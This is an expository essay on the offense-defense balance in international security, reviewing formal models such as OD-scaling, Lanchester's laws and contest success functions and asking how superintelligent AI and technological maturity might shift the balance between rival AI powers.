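# The offense-defense balance as AI drives military technology toward maturity

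## What the offense-defense balance is, and what "mature technology" means

The offense-defense balance, a concept from the study of international security, describes how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to defend, given the means each side has. Since the 1970s, political scientists have used it to explain why conquest was common in some periods and rare in others. Their central prediction is that war becomes more likely when attack becomes easier. The concept has since spread to cybersecurity, biosecurity and the debate over artificial intelligence, where people ask whether a new technology will give more help to those who want to cause damage or to those who want to prevent it.

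The offense-defense balance here is between AI powers, meaning states, factions or AI systems whose military and industrial strength depends on superintelligent AI (AI that outperforms people at practically every intellectual task). Such AI might do a great deal of weapons research in a short time, and rival AI powers could then face each other with weapons and defenses close to the best that physics allows. If attackers had the advantage at that point, a world with several AI powers might stay unstable until one had beaten the others. If defenders had it, rivals could perhaps coexist for a very long time without trusting one another. Before that point, the advantage might also shift between attackers and defenders as both sides invest more.

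### The balance as a ratio of investments

The offense-defense balance is usually defined as a ratio of costs. In *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (2001), Lynn-Jones describes it as the amount a state must invest in offense to offset an adversary's investment in defense, a definition he had defended in 1995 and that goes back to Robert Jervis's 1978 work. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), define it as the cost of the forces the attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome defenses that cost $1 million, the balance is 3:1 and favors the defender. A balance of 1:2 favors the attacker.

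Who would win depends on each side's resources as well as the ratio. A balance of 3:1 protects a defender against an attacker with an equal budget, but an attacker with four times the defender's budget can still break through. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, offers two measures that exclude relative power. One is the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with comparable resources, and the other is the resource advantage an aggressor needs for a given chance of success. He adds that conquest is almost never easier than defense. He calls a period "offense dominant" when attack was easier than usual, even though the ratio may well have stayed above one throughout.

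Measuring the ratio is harder than defining it. Lynn-Jones imagined an annual exercise at the US Army's training center at Fort Irwin. The defending commander receives a fixed budget and buys the conventional weapons and troops that seem best at current prices. The two sides repeat the engagement, with a larger budget for the attacking commander each time, until the attacker wins at an agreed rate, such as 70 or 90 percent. The budget the attacker needs to reach that rate measures the balance. Lynn-Jones compared the result to a consumer price index, whose level is somewhat arbitrary but whose changes over time are informative.

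The exercise shows that a cheaper way to manufacture an old weapon shifts the balance just as a new weapon does, which is important if AI automates industry. The balance might also depend on the scale of the fight, so Lynn-Jones suggested running the exercise with forces of different sizes. Contest success functions, which are formulas for the attacker's expected success given what each side invests, make that dependence explicit.

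### Why there is no single balance

A cost ratio between offense and defense only makes sense for a specific objective. The 2026 essay *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, on the blog The Course Correct, illustrates this with three cases involving invented countries and the same weapons. If Countryland wants half the territory of mountainous Nationplace, the balance is 3:1 in the defender's favor. If Countryland wants all of it, Nationplace must spread a small population along every front, and the balance falls to 1:1. Against a third country with an exposed coast, the balance is 1:2, in the attacker's favor.

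Changing the kind of objective an attacker has can matter far more than changing the objective's size. To conquer a rival, the attacker must defeat the defending forces and then hold their territory. To destroy the rival, it only has to get enough weapons to their targets. Theft may require only one unnoticed route in and out, and coercion can succeed without any attack if the threat of damage is credible.

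Nuclear weapons show how much the offense-defense balance can differ between conquest and destruction. Van Evera held that they made conquest among great powers virtually impossible, and Glaser, as Lynn-Jones reports, concluded that large survivable arsenals gave the superpowers clear defense dominance. Yet neither superpower could have stopped the other's missiles from destroying its cities. Defense against conquest was extremely strong because defense against destruction was extremely weak. A state that overran a nuclear power would probably suffer a second strike, which is retaliation by forces that have survived the first attack. Some scholars, including Richard Betts, object to counting nuclear weapons as defensive at all. Much of this disagreement disappears once each side specifies which objective it means.

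This kind of security also depends on who the attacker is. Retaliation deters an opponent that has something to lose and cares about losing it. The same arsenal provides much less security against an attacker indifferent to its own losses. Defense dominance also did not produce everything that offense-defense theory predicts. Lynn-Jones points out that although the superpowers never fought each other directly, they ran a vigorous arms race, which looks unnecessary in a defense-dominant world, and smaller wars remained frequent.

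Scholars disagree about how much besides technology to include in the balance. Van Evera adds doctrine, geography, the popularity of regimes and the behavior of allies. This lets his version explain more wars, but Betts called it a "gross megavariable", and critics doubt that a second researcher would arrive at the same scores. Lynn-Jones prefers to accept several balances rather than search for a single one, with some set by technology for a whole system of states and others specific to one pair. That seems the right approach to a question about future weapons, because a claim that offense or defense will win means little without an objective, a kind of conflict and a pair of opponents.

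### Two balances in every rivalry

Even a single pair of opponents has two balances, because either could be the attacker. The Course Correct works through a case, using a measure it credits to Glaser and Kaufmann. When Countryland attacks Nationplace, the balance is 3:1. Countryland itself lies open, however, and Nationplace has built its forces for attack, so in the other direction the balance is 1:6. The compound balance is the product of the two:

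3:1 × 1:6 = 3:6 = 1:2

A product below one means that each side gets more from money spent on attack than from the same amount spent on defense. This holds even for Countryland, which is bad at attacking Nationplace. It must outspend Nationplace three to one to attack successfully, but six to one to defend successfully, so it still does better by spending on attack.

For example, suppose Nationplace has a budget of 100 units, each side spends its entire budget on either attack or defense, and the ratios hold at every scale.

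| Countryland's budget | If Countryland attacks | If Nationplace attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Fails (needs 300) | Succeeds (needs 33) |
| 400 | Succeeds (needs 300) | Succeeds (needs 67) |
| 800 | Succeeds (needs 300) | Fails (needs 133) |

In the middle row, where Countryland's budget is between three and six times Nationplace's, whichever country attacks wins. Such a range exists whenever the compound balance is below one. When the compound balance is above one, there is instead a range of budgets in which neither country can win by attacking. For example, if Countryland fortifies its border and the second balance improves from 1:6 to 1:1, the compound balance becomes 3:1, and both countries are safe when Countryland's budget is between one and three times Nationplace's.

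None of this makes war certain. James Fearon has argued that easy conquest should make states more careful, because war then carries a greater risk of total defeat. Van Evera finds the logic sound but knows of very few policymakers who reasoned that way. His evidence concerns human leaders, and AI systems that plan for war might be more likely to reason that way.

A change that favors defense between two rivals can also favor offense against a third. In the essay's continuation, the new walls also protect the country on the exposed coast from its own biological weapons, which it had been afraid to use because they could spread back to it. Its balance with Countryland drops to 1:50. The geometric mean of 1:50 and 3:1 is roughly 1:4, so the system now favors offense, though The Course Correct concedes that there is no settled way to combine balances across pairs. An average is probably the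 wrong measure when a single war could be catastrophic.

### Striking first, and telling offense from defense

The investment ratio, which guides what a power should buy over a period of years, is easy to confuse with first-strike advantage. First-strike advantage is the gain from attacking before the opponent does, using the forces both sides already have, and it affects how tempted a power is to attack at a given moment.

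Striking first can be an advantage even when the balance of investments favors the defender. If two powers have accurate missiles standing in the open, whichever fires first destroys the other's missiles on the ground, so in a crisis both have reason to hurry. But a modest sum spent on silos or concealment might remove that incentive, and if so, the balance of investments favored the defender even while the missiles were exposed. The pressure to fire first comes from missiles being easy to destroy before launch, not from their being easy to shoot down in flight.

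The offense-defense balance is distinct from the advantage of striking first, but it affects how large that advantage is. Van Evera considers a surprise attack that reverses the ratio of forces, so that a side outnumbered two to one now outnumbers its enemy two to one. The reversal achieves little if conquest requires a superiority of three to one, but it decides the war if conquest requires only 1.5 to one. A strong defense therefore weakens the incentive to strike first in a crisis as well as discouraging planned aggression, at least when the objective is conquest. If the objective is to disarm a rival, both sides may still have reason to strike first.

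Distinguishability, whether an observer can tell offensive forces from defensive ones, is separate from the offense-defense balance. Delegates to the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 tried to limit "offensive" weapons and failed. A few items are nearly unambiguous, such as Lynn-Jones's example of military bridging equipment, which mainly helps an invader cross rivers inside enemy territory. Most are ambiguous. Anti-aircraft missiles look defensive, but Egypt relied on them for cover when it attacked Israel in 1973. So even when defense is cheap, a peaceful state may have no way to prove that it is peaceful.

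Realists disagree about whether a state's military posture reveals its intentions at all, as Blagden (2021) explains in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* Defensive realists, who think restraint is often the best route to security, allow that a state might infer another's intentions from the forces it builds. Offensive realists, who think the international system itself rewards aggression, expect aggressors to make any such signal unreliable. If new software could switch machines from guarding to attacking, that would presumably strengthen the offensive realists' case.

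### Technological maturity

A civilization is technologically mature when it has developed nearly every capability that is physically possible and worth building. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term, which he defines as a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum feasibly achievable. In war, technologically mature powers would know how to build the best possible weapons and defenses. Real powers might only approach this limit, perhaps at different speeds.

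Mature technology means knowing how to build things, whether or not they have been built. An AI power could have every useful design but few factories or defenses and little energy. Investment therefore continues after maturity, and the balance can keep shifting as stocks of weapons and defenses grow.

Between powers with mature technology, new inventions no longer shift the balance, as cannon did when they made castles easier to attack and forced fortress builders to find an answer. This might help defenders. The working notes *offense defense balance* (2025) list rapid technological change among the conditions that favor offense. They don't explain why, but one plausible reason is that a new weapon meets defenses designed against the old ones. If attackers get much of their advantage this way today, they would lose it at maturity. Maturity would also close what Van Evera calls windows,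 periods in which a power is tempted to attack before a rival pulls ahead, to the extent that the expected lead is technological.

The narrow, technological definition of the balance also fits better at maturity than it does now. Lynn-Jones had to assume that technology spreads fairly quickly to treat it as common to all states. Two powers that have reached maturity can, by definition, choose from the same designs, so any remaining difference between them comes from something other than the technology available to them.

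Even when both sides have mature technology, other differences can still decide a conflict. One power may have several times the matter, energy and industry of another, and an offense-defense ratio near one will not protect the weaker side from that. Position also matters, because distance gives warning and a power with everything in one place is easier to destroy than one that has spread out. Surprise is still possible, but more limited. Each side knows every kind of weapon the other could have, but it may not know how many there are, where they are or when they will arrive. Unequal growth can also give one side a temporary advantage, even when neither has anything left to invent. It is disputed whether superior intelligence would still help once the hardware is equal. The definition of maturity also does not imply that the final balance favors defense, or that it tilts the same way for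 conquest, destruction and theft.

All the evidence on such a contest is indirect. Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions, but not whether those assumptions hold for real weapons. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager 2024), for example, treats the balance as a parameter and traces how the equilibrium between states changes with it. The history of weapons and the wars of recent years supply actual costs and outcomes, but for technology far from its limits. Measurements of AI in cyber operations are much more current but have the same weakness. Proofs about software and calculations from physical law come closer to results that no later invention could overturn, but each covers only a small part of a war. Engineers have also projected what unbuilt machines might do, and reliability calculations can estimate how much of a dispersed system would survive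 an attack. For questions that none of these methods can answer, the only evidence is the judgment of people who have thought about the problem, and they disagree.

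## Formal models of how the balance changes as both sides invest more

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) presents simple models of ground invasion and cyberattack in which the balance depends on how much both sides invest. In both models, when the two sides' investments grow together, the attacker gains at first and the defender gains later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling. People usually quote a balance such as 3:1 without accounting for this effect of scale. For AI powers, OD-scaling would mean that a military buildup could favor attackers in its early stages and defenders in its late ones, even if only the number of weapons changed.

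### Contest success functions and two metrics

A contest success function relates the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D to the attacker's expected success, E[S]:

E[S] = F(A, D)

Success can be any quantity that suits the objective, such as territory taken, ships hit or victory. Investment can mean money, capabilities such as armored divisions, or the utility that a side gives up to get them. The choice of investment measure matters for AI because automation could multiply the capabilities that a fixed budget buys. An AI power whose military spending stays flat may still be investing far more each year, as measured by the capabilities that decide battles.

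Garfinkel and Dafoe define two metrics on this function. Ratio-for-success is the defender's investment divided by the smallest attacking investment that reaches a chosen level of success. Success-from-a-ratio is the success that an attacker can expect at a chosen ratio of investments, for example when the two budgets are equal. Both metrics depend on D, so both can change as budgets grow. A rise is offensive scaling and a fall is defensive scaling. (Their ratio puts the defender's investment on top, so a higher number means an easier attack. The ratios below keep the usual order, in which 3:1 favors the defender.)

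A wall along a whole border is worth much more than twice as much as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can go around the shorter wall. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian frontier, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany's successful plan in 1940 exploited the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defense would have done better if both sides had had twice the resources. Nobody can check this claim, but it illustrates the idea behind their models.

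### Invasion across a front

In the invasion model, the attacker can strike at any of N points along a front. The defender cannot tell which points the attacker will choose, so it spreads its force evenly. Crowded troops get in one another's way and make better targets for artillery, so there is a maximum useful concentration, M, at any point. The attacker fills as many points as it can to that limit. The defender's local advantage, B, is the ratio of attackers to defenders needed to break through. At each point, the force that gets through equals the number of attackers minus B times the number of defenders, or zero if that result is negative.

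In an example with 10 points, equal forces and a breakthrough ratio of 2:1, at most one unit of force can usefully fight at any one point.

| Size of each force | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Force that breaks through | Share of the attacking force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.2 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 1.2 | 40% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.8 | 20% |
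| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 0% |

When each side has a force of 1, the attacker sends everything to a single point, loses 0.2 to the 0.1 defenders there, and gets 0.8 through. When each side has 2, the attacker loses a larger share but attacks at two points and gets more through in total. When each side has 5, every point holds 0.5 defenders, which is enough to stop the largest force that can fit there.

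The force needed for an attack follows the same pattern. To get one unit through, the attacker needs a force of 1.4 against a defending force of 1, a balance of 1.4:1. Against a defending force of 2, it needs 1.8, so the balance falls to 0.9:1. Against 4 it needs 5 (1.25:1), and against 4.5 it needs 10 (about 2.2:1). Against 5, no attacking force is large enough. This protects the defender much more than a fixed ratio would, because an attacker with enough resources can always overcome a fixed ratio. Once D reaches N × M / B, an attacker with a hundred times the defender's resources does no better than one with equal resources.

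That result depends heavily on the limit on concentration. Without it, the attacker would send its whole force to one point and 80 percent would get through, however large the force, so growth would always favor the attacker. The limit clearly applies to infantry and tanks, but it is much less clear that it applies to weapons that pack enormous destructive power into a small space.

The military theorist Basil Liddell Hart described the idea behind the model in 1960, arguing that a defender needs a certain ratio of troops to space, below which an attacker can find or make gaps. Stephen Biddle and colleagues later built a simulation with several dozen parameters, far more detailed than the model, and it also produces OD-scaling. Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate the mechanism with the Normandy landings of 1944. Allied deception forced Germany to spread its troops among many plausible landing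 sites, while the Allies seem to have concentrated nearly as many troops as they usefully could, with serious congestion on Sword Beach. Germany might have held every plausible site if both sides had had much larger forces, and the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve anything inland if both forces had been much smaller.

### The search for software flaws

The cyberattack model concerns zero days, which are software vulnerabilities that an attacker knows and the defender does not. A system contains N flaws, both sides search for them, and neither side's discoveries depend on the other's. One unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none remain. The attacker's expected number of zero days is the number of flaws it finds, multiplied by the fraction the defender has missed:

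E[S] = A × (N − D) / N, for A and D up to N

If there are 10 flaws and both sides put in equal effort, the attacker has 0.9 zero days on average when each side finds one flaw. The average peaks at 2.5 when each finds five, since the defender has then missed about half the flaws the attacker knows. It falls to 1.6 when each finds eight, and to zero when both find all ten.

The low end of this curve is consistent with a 2005 argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla. He held that defenders gain little from searching for flaws, because an attacker is unlikely to have found the same ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept this when both sides have found only a small share of the flaws, but expect it to fail once defenders find most of them.

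Finding most of the flaws may not be enough for the defender, though. Suppose a large system has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 990, or 99 percent. The attacker still expects to have 9.9 zero days, and may need only one. In a larger system, the defender must find a larger share of the flaws to make much difference to an attacker who needs only one. The model leaves open how quickly AI can reach that share, which has to be measured.

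### Four conditions that produce OD-scaling

Garfinkel and Dafoe generalize from the two cases. In the general model, the attack surface consists of separate routes, each side's investment covers some routes more fully than others, and each route has its own contest success function. Four conditions are together sufficient for OD-scaling:

- *Local defense superiority.* An attack along a route that the defender covers as fully as possible achieves approximately nothing.
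- *Defensive saturation.* Above some level of investment, the defender covers every route as fully as possible.
- *Gap exploitation.* At some lower level of investment, the attacker's coverage of at least one route is likely to exceed the defender's by enough for an attack there to achieve something.
- *Aggregative success.* The attack as a whole achieves something if it does so on any route, and approximately nothing if it fails on all of them.

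An attacker that invests nothing achieves nothing. As both sides invest more, the defender still leaves gaps, and the attacker succeeds overall if it gets through any one of them. At high investment, the defender covers every route fully, so the attack fails on all of them. The attacker's success must therefore rise from zero and later return to zero.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a conflict that violates one of them might still show the pattern. They are most useful as a checklist for weapons that do not exist yet. If nothing can stop a weapon even where the defender has done everything possible, local defense superiority fails, and the argument gives no reason to expect more investment to eventually help the defender.

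### Missiles and drone swarms

Missile defense is the case where Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that saturation can occur. They use a formula from a textbook by Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress. An attacker fires A missiles at a ship, and the defender fires D interceptors, divided evenly among the missiles. Each interceptor destroys its missile with probability P, and each surviving missile hits the ship with probability Q:

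E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose every surviving missile hits (Q = 1), interceptors work 80 percent of the time (P = 0.8), and the defender fires two at each missile. A missile survives both with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so 4 of 100 missiles get through, or 40 of 1,000. Whether a ship sinks depends on the number of hits, which rises tenfold even though the share getting through stays at 4 percent.

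The defender can compensate by expanding its arsenal proportionally faster than the attacker does. To keep the expected number of hits at 4, it needs 200 interceptors against 100 missiles but 3,625 against 1,000 (three for each of 375 missiles and four for each of the rest). A tenfold larger attack therefore requires about eighteen times as many interceptors. This disadvantage is fairly mild because each additional interceptor per missile cuts the number of hits by a factor of five. A defender with cheap interceptors could keep up for a long time, so actual prices matter a great deal.

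The formula makes two questionable assumptions. The first is that interceptors miss independently. If a decoy that fools one interceptor fools every other, then 20 of 100 missiles get through, and adding more interceptors of the same type doesn't help. The second is that there is only one target. Suppose instead that the attacker must destroy a given fraction of a rival's forces, and that the number of targets grows along with the number of missiles. If 4 percent of missiles still get through, this growth helps neither side.

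Missiles never saturate in this model because each interceptor can stop only the missile it was fired at, so every route to the ship stays open. A defender might in principle put enough interceptors in the air at once to form a wall that no missile could pass, and the formula would then stop applying. Garfinkel and Dafoe think this is implausible because so many interceptors would interfere with and destroy one another. A ship can also store and launch only a limited number of interceptors.

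Drones defending against other drones might do better. They can hover in a region, coordinate their movements closely and attack several incoming drones one after another, so a large enough swarm might fill the space around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe call OD-scaling plausible but far from certain in this case. If guns or area-effect weapons stop most of the attacking drones, the size of the defending swarm matters less.

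### Lanchester's laws and the role of space

In the best-known equations of combat, equal growth changes nothing. The engineer Frederick Lanchester published them during the First World War. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, sets out the version for aimed fire, in which every unit can engage the enemy at once. With R red units and G green units, which each destroy r and g enemy units per unit of time,

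dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

It follows that rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the battle, so the side whose term is larger at the start wins. A force's strength therefore equals its effectiveness times the square of its numbers, a result known as Lanchester's square law.

Suppose 200 red units attack 100 green units that fight from cover and are three times as effective. Red's strength is 40,000 and green's is 30,000, and red wins with 100 units left. If both sides double their numbers, the strengths are 160,000 and 120,000, and red wins with 200 units left, which is again half its force.

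The square law gives such a different answer from the invasion model because everyone in Lanchester's battle fights everyone else, so there are no gaps to find or fill. In MacKay's example, if green could split the red force in half and fight the halves in turn, each half would have a strength of only 10,000, and green would defeat both with about 58 units left. In the invasion model, the attacker gets this kind of local superiority by choosing where to mass while the defender has to spread out. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that their model still produces OD-scaling under a more realistic rule for losses. OD-scaling therefore seems to come from the geometry of a front that can fill up, and to depend little on how units destroy each other.

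Lanchester also had a linear law for combat that resembles a series of duels. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) explains that numbers no longer dominate in that case, because strength is effectiveness times numbers, without the square. Equal growth still leaves the ratio of the two sides' strengths unchanged, but growth may move a battle from one law to the other. *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019) gives expressions that follow the square law for small forces and approach the linear law for large ones. If the change comes at the same size for both sides, it would reverse the outcome of the example above, since the linear law gives red a strength of 200 and green 300. Defenders behind cover are often outnumbered but individually more effective, so this would be a separate reason for large conflicts to favor them.

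### What happens when the assumptions change

The assumption that matters most for AI powers is probably the fixed attack surface. In both OD-scaling models, investment grows while the number of points or flaws stays the same. If the surface grows as fast as investment, saturation never occurs. With 10 points and forces of 2, a force of 1.2 breaks through. With 20 points and forces of 4, a force of 2.4 does. Similarly, if a system doubles in size and both sides double their effort, the expected number of zero days doubles. OD-scaling therefore requires investment to grow faster than what the defender has to protect. Attackers would keep gaining indefinitely against an AI power that expanded its territory, industry and software as fast as its defenses. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) claims that an exponentially growing "risk surface"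 magnifies the attacker's advantage exponentially. The two models support this only in the sense that the attacker's success grows in proportion to the surface when both sides' investment grows as fast as the surface does.

The vulnerability model also assumes that no new flaws appear during the search. Garfinkel and Dafoe are optimistic about the long run only if defenders find the large majority of flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. Defenders must also be able to fix the flaws they find. They can only watch some weaknesses, such as a long coastline or a large staff that a spy could infiltrate. Because a defender's attention is limited, the attacker may benefit more if both sides get better at finding such weaknesses.

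Another assumption, that the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated, is unfavorable to the defender. If both sides always found the same flaws in the same order, equal effort would leave the attacker with no zero days. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimized tools might overlap more in what they find than human experts do, and that this could offset some or all of the attacker's early gains from automation. The overlap might be especially large at technological maturity, when both sides know the best ways to search. But an attacker has a strong incentive to search where the defender is unlikely to look.

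Both models also assume a single round in which each side commits everything it has. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that more rounds would not usually change the pattern, and they find that it holds when reinforcements can arrive during a battle, but they have not studied repeated attacks in depth. Repeated attacks could help either side. An attacker could use its first waves to wear down the defender's coverage, while a defender that survived the first wave would know where to send its reserves.

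The clearest results assume that both sides increase their investment together. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which concerns the cybersecurity of organizations that are slow to modernize, objects that OD-scaling is relevant only if defenders invest. In the vulnerability model, if the defender keeps finding 2 of 10 flaws while the attacker goes from finding 2 to all 10, the expected number of zero days rises from 1.6 to 8.

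Defenders may even have good reason not to invest. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), the defender moves first and chooses the investment that minimizes the cost of defense plus the expected loss from attack. Enough defense to remove the attacker's incentive could cost more than the loss it would prevent. That problem seems less likely to keep an AI power from investing, since the expected loss in the model grows with what is at stake, and a power facing destruction could lose nearly everything. Such a power might still be too poor to reach saturation, or start investing too late.

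### Why AI acts mainly through quantity

Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish three ways technology can affect the balance. It can create a new form of conflict, as computers did with cyberattack. It can change the contest success function of an existing form of conflict, as machine guns and barbed wire did for European land war. It can also change how much each side invests, either by making states richer or by making weapons cheaper and more capable.

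Scholars have mostly neglected the effect of quantity, understandably, because they were mostly studying armies, and technology does much less to multiply soldiers than software and robots. Running another copy of a program costs little, and the cost falls as computing gets cheaper. Paul Scharre, who studies military robotics, has suggested that manufacturing costs could fall far enough for swarms of billions of drones. An army growing to that size could pass through the whole OD-scaling curve in a few years.

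At technological maturity, nothing is left to invent, so only quantity can still change. Before maturity, superintelligent research might change all three at once. A new kind of weapon could open routes that no existing defense covers and return both sides to the low end of a new curve, where more investment helps the attacker. OD-scaling therefore favors defenders much more if invention has stopped and production continues than if both are accelerating.

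*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) considers leading AI developers that must defend against misuse of somewhat weaker systems. They can usually rely on their own systems performing better, but that lead shrinks as a field approaches a performance ceiling. The feasibility of defense then depends on whether the capability itself favors offense or defense.

### When defense gives the attacker more to gain

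In the models so far, an attacker uses its investment to find or overwhelm gaps. It could also use it to make the defender's existing equipment work less well. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models this for cybersecurity. The probability of a breach is

q = q₀h / [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds)]

Here q₀ is the probability before either side invests in AI, d is the defender's investment, and s is the breadth of the signals available to the defender. The attacker's investment increases h, which represents the potency of attacks, and reduces δ, which represents how well each unit of defense works.

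If the defender has invested nothing, the attacker gains nothing by making defenses less effective. Suppose q₀ = 0.5, h and s both equal 1, and the attacker can cut the effectiveness of defenses, δ, from 1 to 0.5. If the defender's investment, d, is 0, the breach probability stays at 50 percent. If d = 3, it rises from 20 to about 29 percent. The defender's investment has given the attacker something worth undermining, which Bono calls the erosion premium. If d = 100, the breach probability rises by less than one percentage point, because so much defense remains even after its effectiveness has halved.

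The attacker's incentive to invest can therefore rise and then fall as the defender invests. This curve resembles OD-scaling, but it describes how much the attacker wants to invest rather than how well the attacker does. The outcome depends on how easily attackers can erode defenses. If erosion is slow, attackers give up against a moderately capable defender, and if it is fast, both sides settle into heavy spending. Bono proves that an interior equilibrium is unique under certain conditions on the shape of h and δ, which exclude defenses whose effectiveness collapses exponentially.

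Whether erosion has a floor matters for mature technology. In Bono's illustrative form, δ falls toward zero as the attacker invests more. If physical limits instead meant that a defense kept some of its effectiveness against every possible countermeasure, a defender that could afford to keep investing could eventually push the breach probability as low as it liked.

Bono's main result concerns the number of surfaces N that a defender must protect. The relevant quantity is the effect of the attacker's next unit of investment divided by the effect of the defender's. If the defender's capacity to process signals is fixed and must be divided among its surfaces, this ratio starts at

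R₀ = αN / [δ₀s(1 + γ(N − 1))]

where α is the initial potency of the attacker's AI, δ₀ is the initial effectiveness of defense, and γ measures how far evidence of an attack on one surface helps detect attacks on the others. Suppose R₀ is 0.1 for a single surface. With 100 surfaces and no sharing of evidence (γ = 0), it rises to 10, strongly in the attacker's favor. With full sharing (γ = 1), it stays at 0.1 however many surfaces there are. Even γ = 0.1 brings it down to about 0.92.

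So a growing attack surface need not favor the attacker if the defender can learn from every attack at once. The model treats γ as given and leaves out the resources needed to raise it. Bono also argues, from economic reasoning rather than from the model, that separate organizations will spend too much on private defenses that merely redirect attackers to others, and too little on sharing evidence. An AI power that ran all its defenses as one system might largely avoid that problem.

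### Whether a stronger defense leaves states better off

OD-scaling ends with defenders safe, but states may fare badly before then. Trager, Daniel Bressler and Allan Dafoe model how shifts in the balance affect the welfare of two identical states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Welfare is highest when defense has a large advantage, because a small arsenal is enough to deter attack. As offense gets easier, each state must spend more on deterrence, and eventually peace breaks down.

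Past that point, further offensive advantage makes states better off again, because they spend less on arms and their wars end sooner. States arm most heavily when attack and defense are evenly matched, since arms then have the most effect on who wins. As offense becomes stronger, the outcome depends more on who attacks and less on who has the larger army, so arms spending falls. Wars end sooner because individual operations are more likely to be decisive. Welfare is therefore lowest at intermediate levels of offensive advantage. The paper's examples include Japan, where more than a century of war among local lords ended around 1600, after new technology and organization made it possible to conquer and hold large areas.

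The benefits of stronger offense depend on the objective being conquest, because in the model the winner takes over the loser's resources and no longer needs an army. Weapons that could easily destroy a rival but not capture anything of value would not bring those benefits. The model also accounts separately for the cost of war. Attacking is not worthwhile, even when success is certain, if victory costs more than the sum of half the value of the issues in dispute, the discounted value of the loser's territory, and the discounted value of the arms spending that victory would save. Trager and his co-authors call this the Pyrrhic victory condition and suggest that nuclear weapons may satisfy it.

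The model also shows that war can be rational even when defense has the advantage. If the prize is large enough and armed peace is expensive, a state may prefer to attack an opponent that is not attacking, even at unfavorable odds. This weakens the case for optimism about OD-scaling. In the welfare model, the best outcome is strong, cheap defense. Under OD-scaling, defense becomes strong only after both sides have invested heavily, so arms spending would still be a burden unless AI had made those investments cheap relative to the states' economies.

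Leaders have often overestimated how well an attack would go, as Austria-Hungary did in Serbia in 1914, Germany in the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq in Iran in 1980. Trager and his co-authors warn that OD-scaling would make this mistake easier, because leaders used to small arsenals would expect more from an attack than it could achieve once both sides had large ones.

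## What the history of weapons shows about changes in the balance

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that the balance has not moved far despite centuries of growth in technology and military investment. If the balance depends on how much of each the two sides have, that growth should have moved it a long way. Tabarrok was responding to fears that AI will give attackers a huge advantage, and his evidence is that attacks have done about as much damage after each technological revolution as before it. Political scientists who study the wars themselves mostly find large swings in the balance, but they disagree about when these happened and how much weapons caused them.

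### The case for a stable balance

Tabarrok's main evidence is a chart of the share of people killed in war each year from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies greatly from year to year but has almost no long-run trend. It was about the same in 1640, when people fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had tanks and aircraft. Technology advanced fairly smoothly over the same period, so Tabarrok doubts that it explains the variation.

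He adds two examples that cover shorter periods. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks do not destroy a large share of the online economy, and no country has gained a decisive advantage from them. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper, and biological attacks have not become noticeably more frequent or damaging. The genome example is weak evidence. A commenter on the essay pointed out on the forum LessWrong that sequencing had been affordable for only about eight years, and that earlier price cuts would have changed nothing because sequencing was still far too expensive.

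Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that every attacker is also a defender. An invader must hold what it conquers, and hackers must protect their own systems. If a technology makes invasion easier, each side gains as an attacker and loses as a defender, so their relative power may hardly change. But two equally powerful countries are still in danger if both are easy to invade, because whichever attacks first may win. The explanation also fails for an attacker with nothing to protect, such as someone who wants to destroy the world.

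He later argued by analogy with oil that the more a new weapon threatens, the more the defender can afford to spend on stopping it. The many people who predicted in the 2000s that scarce oil would ruin the economy had overlooked substitutes. If oil doubles from $100 to $200 a barrel, a plastics manufacturer can switch to $150 worth of vegetable oil, so the price of the substitute limits the damage. Similarly, when accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot a president, the president's guards responded with armored cars and bulletproof glass. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would buy any countermeasure that cost less than the carrier.

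Under this second argument, the balance does move. A defender that must buy an expensive countermeasure to a cheap weapon has to invest more relative to the attacker, and is worse off in that sense even if nobody dies. The argument implies only that losses stay stable, provided that a countermeasure exists, costs less than what it protects and arrives in time. It is also strongest when the defender is much richer than the attacker. A government can outspend an assassin many thousands of times over, but it has no such advantage over a rival of its own size.

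### Why deaths are a poor measure

A reply, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, objects that the balance is specific to a pair of opponents and a territory, whereas the chart combines data from the whole world. Deaths can also rise when defense gets stronger, because wars then last longer. The First World War, famous for the strength of its defenses, is one of the chart's peaks. Several commenters on LessWrong thought the death rate mainly reflects how many losses nations will accept before they give up. If so, it might stay within the same range whatever the weapons were.

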